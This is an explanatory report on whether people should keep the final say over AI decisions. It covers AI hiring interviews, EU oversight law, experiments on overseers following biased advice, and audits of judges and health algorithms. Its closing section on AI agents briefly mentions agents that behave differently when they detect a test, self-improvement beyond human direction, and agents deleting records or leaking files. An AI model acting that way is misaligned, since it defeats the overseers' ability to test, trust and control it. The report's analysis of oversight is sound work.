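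One month is also a short time, even in call centres. In the newest version, revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. PSG had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid position there as chief AI economist after the experiment.

### What the transcripts show

Human recruiters varied a good deal in how they used the guide. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The median was nine topics for the AI and five for the recruiters. Some of this difference was reasonable, because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a basic requirement, such as living close enough to the job.

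But recruiters also departed further from the interview guide's order and wording than the AI did. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a summary of a January 2026 version of the study, reports that the correlation between the order of topics in the interview and in the guide was 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for recruiters. On a measure of how similar the questions were to the guide's, the AI scored 0.59 and recruiters 0.43.

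Two similar applicants could leave very different evidence depending on who interviewed them. One might have explained a gap in employment, while the other never had the chance. This noise enters before anyone makes a decision, and a careful recruiter reading the file afterwards can't remove it. Jabarian and Henkel credit the AI with "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more uniform but still responded to each applicant.

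They also found that AI interviews drew out more of what recruiters reward, such as longer exchanges and a richer vocabulary. These features predict job offers after human interviews, but that doesn't show that they predict good work. Applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer, and applicants generally asked the AI fewer. Fewer questions may make an interview more efficient for the firm, but applicants also use questions to decide whether to take the job.

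Better evidence may not be the whole explanation, because the recruiter making the decision had also conducted the interview when it was done by a human, but had never spoken to the applicant when it was done by AI. In the in-person applications, where recruiters had to record their scores, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points after a human interview but only 7.1 points after an AI interview. After AI interviews, recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the English test instead.

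That is odd if the AI helped mainly by making interviews more informative. Recruiters may have distrusted the AI, or they may have been less swayed by personal impressions when they had not met the applicant. Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that relying more on a test could itself improve hiring. Adding a group in which one recruiter conducted the interview and another decided from the recording would show how much of the gain came from the AI.

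*Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the information. Every candidate completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the AI's report on it. Compared with the other recruiters, they chose candidates with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills, as assessed by the AI. The report therefore changed whom they picked, but it also included the AI's evaluation of the candidate, which PSG's recruiters did not get.

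The AI interviewed people sooner, but recruiters took longer to review the results, so hiring was no faster. Among successful applicants who had applied online, the median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human interviewer.

### Whether applicants want an AI interviewer

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Convenience is a likely reason, since the AI could call at any time, including straight after the invitation. When applicants didn't respond to the invitation, the AI called to explain the options and ask which they preferred, which may also have raised that share.

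Applicants in the two assigned groups were about equally willing to recommend PSG, although those who spoke to the AI found the conversation less natural. Applicants refused to continue with a machine in 5% of AI interviews, and the system failed in 7%. Among survey respondents, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. The difference is promising, but only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and just 22 in the human group reported discrimination. The survey also measured what applicants felt, not whether recruiters treated men and women equally when making offers.

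Applicants may not mind being interviewed by AI as long as a human makes the final decision. PSG's applicants knew that a human would decide, whichever interviewer they chose. The 78% is therefore compatible with the results of *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), in which 77% of 1,911 respondents chose hypothetical hiring processes that involved a human more often than those run by AI alone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, also cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them.

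Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have jobs react less favourably to AI interviews. The PSG experiment could not fully detect this because it randomised people who had already applied. Anyone who avoided the company because of its AI interviews would be missing from both groups.

Applicants who chose an AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37. An employer could therefore treat the choice itself as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi from the same experiment, in which weaker applicants do worse when firms use the choice this way than when firms assign interviewers at random.

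### A recommendation or better evidence

In both studies a person made the hiring decision, but the machines contributed at different points. The colour-coded test gave managers a recommendation, and the managers who most often overruled it made worse hires, much as most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their risk score. PSG's AI gave recruiters fuller and more uniform interviews but no recommendation, and the recruiters hired more people who started the job and stayed for a month.

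Jabarian and Henkel compared two ways of interviewing, not recruiters' decisions with those of a formula, so their study doesn't show that PSG's recruiters made better decisions than Hoffman and colleagues' managers. Researchers could use PSG's records to run something close to Hoffman and colleagues' test. They could count how often each recruiter made an offer to someone with low test scores while rejecting similar applicants with higher ones, and check whether those hires left sooner. If they did, the AI would have improved the evidence without correcting the recruiters' poor judgement, and PSG could gain still more by limiting such exceptions.

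## Should a person keep the final say over AI?

European law comes closest to requiring human control over decisions such as bail, treatment and hiring, mainly through Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and Article 22 of its data protection law. Most of the courts, hospitals and firms in the audits are outside the EU, but their experience is useful for judging whether such rules can work.

### What the law requires

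Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for recruitment, many of those for police and courts, and AI in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system.

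For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, Article 14 requires that a person can override the AI, but it doesn't require a person to consider every case.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates below.

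| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a résumé-screening tool bought in November 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

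Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the GDPR, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

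The word "solely" limits Article 22 considerably. The article probably wouldn't cover PSG's AI interviews in the Philippines, because a recruiter made each decision, but it would cover software that rejected applicants without anyone reading their applications. An employer can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. Under European regulators' guidance, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

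The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* that a draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position in October. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

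Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The audits suggest a further weakness, which is that Article 14 warns only about relying too much on AI, while the radiologists and most of the mid-Atlantic judges relied on it too little.

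### Whether overseers catch biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI, which was discriminatory for some and programmed to be fair for others.

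Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair AI, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

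Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. In some circumstances the AI influenced even people who thought its recommendations were poor.

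Both experiments used hypothetical decisions, and people may take more care when a real person's job is at stake. But more care might not have helped much, because an overseer who sees a single recommendation to reject a qualified woman can't tell whether the AI would have rejected a man with the same record. The bias shows up only across many cases, or in paired tests that change only the applicant's sex.

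People can sometimes recognise bad advice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who decided which calls to a child welfare hotline needed investigation. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, which could make a wrong score look implausible. Participants in the résumé experiment had much less information to check the AI's advice against.

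### When overrides add errors

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | People and AI together |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 better |
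| Against whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse |
| Against people, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 better |
| Against the AI, where the AI was better than people | 0.54 worse |

Supporters and critics of human oversight can both cite this research because of the results in the first two rows. People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person usually made the results worse. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, but the research included far fewer of these.

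The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models were released. In most of them, a person saw the AI's output and then decided, which is only one way to divide the work. The averages also combine very different tasks, so they can't predict the result in a particular court or hospital.

Some simple arithmetic shows why overrides so easily do harm. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. An overseer reverses a share b of the wrong decisions and a share a of the right ones. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if

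e × b > (1 − e) × a.

If an AI gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, an overseer who reverses 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones corrects 40 errors and creates 90 new ones. The total rises from 100 to 150, even though this overseer is four times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. To keep the total from rising, the overseer would have to be at least nine times as likely. If the AI got only 1% of decisions wrong, the overseer would have to be at least 99 times as likely.

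This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. The overseer in the example does more good than harm if each error they correct would have done more than 2.25 times as much harm as each error they introduce. Human review is therefore easier to justify where a few of the AI's errors could be catastrophic and reviewers can spot those errors.

### False assurance or poor design

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of on whoever chose the algorithm.

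Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiments on biased advice support Green's claim about oversight. It is harder to settle what should happen when the evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal, the agency would carry on without the algorithm. In a bail court, that means relying on judges who have never had to pass such a test, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have failed it.

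Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that judges are inconsistent and biased, and cite evidence that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after a local university's football team unexpectedly lost. But they accept that many criminal justice algorithms have been no more accurate than judges, and that some have made racial disparities worse. They call algorithms "fragile" because a single bad design choice, such as predicting the wrong outcome, can ruin the result.

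When algorithms fail, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue, the cause is usually poor construction. Agencies often buy software from companies that know more about its weaknesses than the agencies do, and few regulators require tests before it is used, whereas new medicines must go through randomised trials. Designers also tend to neglect what Ludwig and Mullainathan call the override problem, the question of when a person should depart from an algorithm's advice. The person may have information the algorithm lacks, so designers should not aim to make people follow it as often as possible.

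They are more hopeful about algorithms than about people because an algorithm's faults are easier to find and fix. Their example is New York's risk tool, which their research centre helped to build.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool recommends release | 32% | 41% |
| New tool recommends release | 83.9% | 83.5% |

Redesigning the tool removed a nine-point gap in its recommendations, but judges then turned the nearly equal recommendations into a three-point gap in favour of white defendants. Equal recommendation rates don't prove that the tool treats people with the same potential for misconduct alike. Still, nobody could have redesigned a judge in the same way. The argument that algorithms are easier to correct depends on outsiders having access to the algorithm and its data, which companies often refuse, and on somebody having both the power and a reason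 to correct what they find.

People can also influence the machine's advice before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, many of them officers who calculate risk scores in Virginia. These officers can formally override a recommendation if they give a written reason, but some also changed scores informally through the way they recorded facts. One said it was unclear what counts as 20 hours of work a week, and that he didn't care whether the person paid tax on it. Officers also suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, which left those defendants without a score. A public defender said that courts could hold this against them. An audit that looked only at judges' overrides would miss what officers and jail staff do beforehand.

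### Whether people have a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers several possible grounds for a right to have a human, rather than a machine, make the state's decisions about a person. They include accuracy, a chance to take part in the decision, and the need for reasons. Huq finds that none justifies a general right. Human decisions can also be inaccurate, and an official's stated reasons may not be the real ones, as may have happened with some magistrates' comments in Harris County. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one from a system built and tested with accuracy, equality, privacy and fair procedure in mind.

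A right to be judged by a well-calibrated system would be a better safeguard than a hurried official who approves everything. But a person who receives an unfair decision can't tell from their own case whether the system is well calibrated. The right would mean little without regular audits and a way to challenge unfair decisions, even when the system has a good average record.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that human is for. They distinguish nine roles. A person might correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or take legal responsibility. A person might also slow the process down, help people use the system, show that human values still count, or keep a job that a machine could do.

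These roles require different skills and working conditions. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs regular practice, while someone who explains a refusal needs time with the applicant. Crootof and colleagues also warn against assuming that adding a person to a machine automatically combines the strengths of both, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results show that this assumption is wrong.

The audits mostly measure how well people correct errors, so they can't refute arguments for human decisions that rest on something else, such as accountability. Unlike a risk score, a judge can be questioned, appealed against and, in some places, voted out. But these pressures can also distort decisions, as they seem to have done before elections in the mid-Atlantic city. It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for an error they had no realistic chance of noticing.

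Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest a decision is the most important protection in Article 22, and that it involves more than the right to have a person step in. To contest a decision, someone needs to know how it was made and have a chance to argue that it was wrong. A second official who only glances at the same score gives them little chance to do so. This argument supports having a person hear appeals, but it doesn't show that a person must make the first decision.

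The argument from dignity is that people should not be mere objects of a calculation, especially when the state may take away their liberty. A defendant may reasonably want to be judged by someone who understands what a night in jail is like and has to listen before ordering one. Better accuracy wouldn't fully answer this objection, because it is about how the decision is made. However, hearings in Harris County under the old bail schedule typically lasted a minute or two, which left hardly any time to listen. A person also loses dignity when a judge jails them needlessly because of a mistaken prediction.

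### Four kinds of human control

"The final say" can refer to several powers, and a court or company could give some of them to a machine while keeping the others.

| Power | Example in a bail court | Evidence from the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the single case | Jailing a particular defendant | Direct, and often unfavourable to people |
| Choosing the goal and threshold | Predicting missed court dates, and recommending jail above a certain risk | Shows that the choice matters, but not which choice is right |
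| Auditing the system | Checking errors by race after a year | Shows what auditors can find if they have the data |
| Stopping the system | Withdrawing the score from every court | Almost none |

The case for removing human control is strongest for individual decisions, but even there the audits have mixed results. Some judges improved on the risk score, Dane County's commissioners did better than the score they were given, and emergency doctors knew useful things that a standard bleeding score left out. If an audit finds that most people in one setting override badly, that is a reason to restrict overrides there, but it doesn't justify a rule for every setting.

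The audits give no reason to let a machine choose its own goal. How many needless jailings are acceptable to prevent one missed court date is a value judgment that records of past outcomes cannot settle. The Dane County results depended on the weight given to each of these harms. Kentucky's bail recommendations showed that an official who sets the threshold can have more influence than any judge without ever deciding a case.

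People can also exercise power by auditing, as researchers did in each of these studies. The researchers saw thousands of cases at once, with outcomes, while the people they audited saw one case at a time. People auditing an AI would have the same advantage, which suggests that much of the human effort now spent approving individual outputs would do more good in looking for patterns.

Article 14 includes a power to stop a system, but nobody in these studies had to decide when to use that power. Judges can carry on without a bail score, so withdrawing it causes little immediate disruption. Stopping a system is harder once an organisation has dismissed the people who used to do the work, or once they have lost the skill to do it.

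### A health algorithm with the wrong goal

Two of the researchers who audited emergency doctors also found one of the best-known faults in an algorithm. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration.

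At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. If the software had ranked patients by how ill they were, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off instead of 17.7%.

The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, partly because they had worse access to it, so they cost less. Black and white patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions were accurate would have found little wrong, because the mistake was in the choice of what to predict.

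The hospital's doctors also had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers reduced the bias by 84% by changing the software to predict a combined measure of cost and health instead of cost alone.

After the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, and told the company to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. People who could audit the software and change its goal corrected the fault, which had persisted while doctors worked with the software and decided about one patient at a time.

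### AI agents in new settings

All these audits rely on conditions that make past performance a useful guide. Judges, doctors and recruiters make the same kind of decision thousands of times, choose from a few options, and often learn the outcome within months. Researchers can therefore test a model on held-out cases that resemble those it will be used on next.

An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, may meet none of these conditions. An agent with access to a company's email, accounts and software can combine actions in ways nobody has tested, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A risk score can only be too high or too low, while an agent that misunderstands an instruction might delete records or send confidential files to a stranger.

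Even a perfect record would give limited reassurance. If an agent has completed n tasks without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that its disaster rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean tasks, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 disasters in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that future tasks are like past ones, and it doesn't cover an agent that has new abilities or behaves differently when it detects a test.

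The finding that a model ranks defendants better than judges do is very weak evidence that an agent could safely run a court's computer systems. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, *We Need to Draw a Line in the Sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. The UK wants an international agreement that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

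The audits of judges and doctors don't contradict this call, because lasting control over AI depends mainly on the power to set its goals, audit it and stop it. A government could, without contradicting itself, let software release low-risk defendants automatically while insisting that people remain able to shut it down. But the audits show that giving people a power doesn't ensure they will use it well. If a company asks employees to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day, they may come to treat the requests as Kenyan clinicians treated many red alerts. Governments that promise human control will need to test whether the people responsible can detect a dangerous action and stop it in time.

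### Other ways to divide the work

One alternative is to let only people with a good record override the machine, such as the 10% or so of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did better than the risk score. But these people are hard to identify. Suppose that 15% of released defendants commit misconduct and a judge's true rate is 1.5 percentage points below the score's. Even if the score's rate were known exactly, the judge would have to release more than 2,000 defendants before the margin of error was as small as that difference. The city's judges averaged about 600 cases each.

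A court that relied on shorter records would give override rights to some judges who had merely been lucky. Firms that screen thousands of applicants might collect enough data faster, but only if they learned how the rejected applicants would have done. Restricting overrides also makes it harder to notice when someone without override rights has improved. A court could ask judges without those rights to record what they would have decided, but if a judge wanted to release a defendant who was jailed because of the score, the court would not see how that defendant would have behaved after release.

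Another option is to automate clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies how to choose the cases to send. The method uses several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about some individuals, like the sets of decision trees in Harris County. A case goes to a human expert if the models' combined prediction is close to the cutoff, or if small changes in the input alter it. Far fewer errors escaped review than when a single model was checked, though moderately more cases went to experts.

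The benefit depends on how good the experts are at hard cases. In an invented example, an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 cases it is least certain about. If experts decide those 200 cases instead and get 10% wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 60. If the cases are also hard for people and experts get 35% wrong, the total rises to 110. Banerjee and colleagues assume the expert is always right, which the audits give good reason to doubt.

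Routing also misses errors that all the models share. Models trained to predict health costs would all have rated a seriously ill Black patient with low past spending as not needing extra help. Because their predictions matched, the case would have looked certain and wouldn't have been sent to an expert.

Random audits can find some of these shared errors because they select cases regardless of the AI's confidence. An organisation could pick, say, 2% of all decisions at random and have a person decide each one again. The reviewer shouldn't see the AI's answer first, since the Joint Research Centre's participants followed bad advice as readily as good. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, if 300 reviews found no serious errors, the serious error rate would probably be below about 1%.

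Such audits estimate common errors well but will usually miss very rare ones, so appeals and incident reports are still necessary. Reviewers can also be wrong. The doctors who graded Penda's visits agreed with each other only somewhat more often than they would have by chance, and a reviewer who shares the AI's prejudice will approve its mistakes. Where possible, auditors should also compare decisions with outcomes.

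In mutual checking, a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and somebody else settles any disagreement. This avoids the double counting that misled radiologists when they saw an AI's predictions. In the Swedish mammography workflow, by contrast, the software helped radiologists as they read the mammograms.

How well it works depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical yes-or-no cases. The person and the AI each get 100 wrong, and a third reader settles 90% of their disagreements correctly.

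| Overlap between their mistakes | Both wrong | Disagreements | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 10 | 180 | 28 |
| Half | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Complete | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If a person and an AI make all the same mistakes, the organisation pays for two decisions and gains nothing. An AI trained to copy people's past decisions is likely to share many of their mistakes, while one trained on outcomes may share fewer. Before committing to the extra work, a hospital could measure the overlap by having its doctors and the AI separately read a few thousand old scans whose diagnoses are now known.
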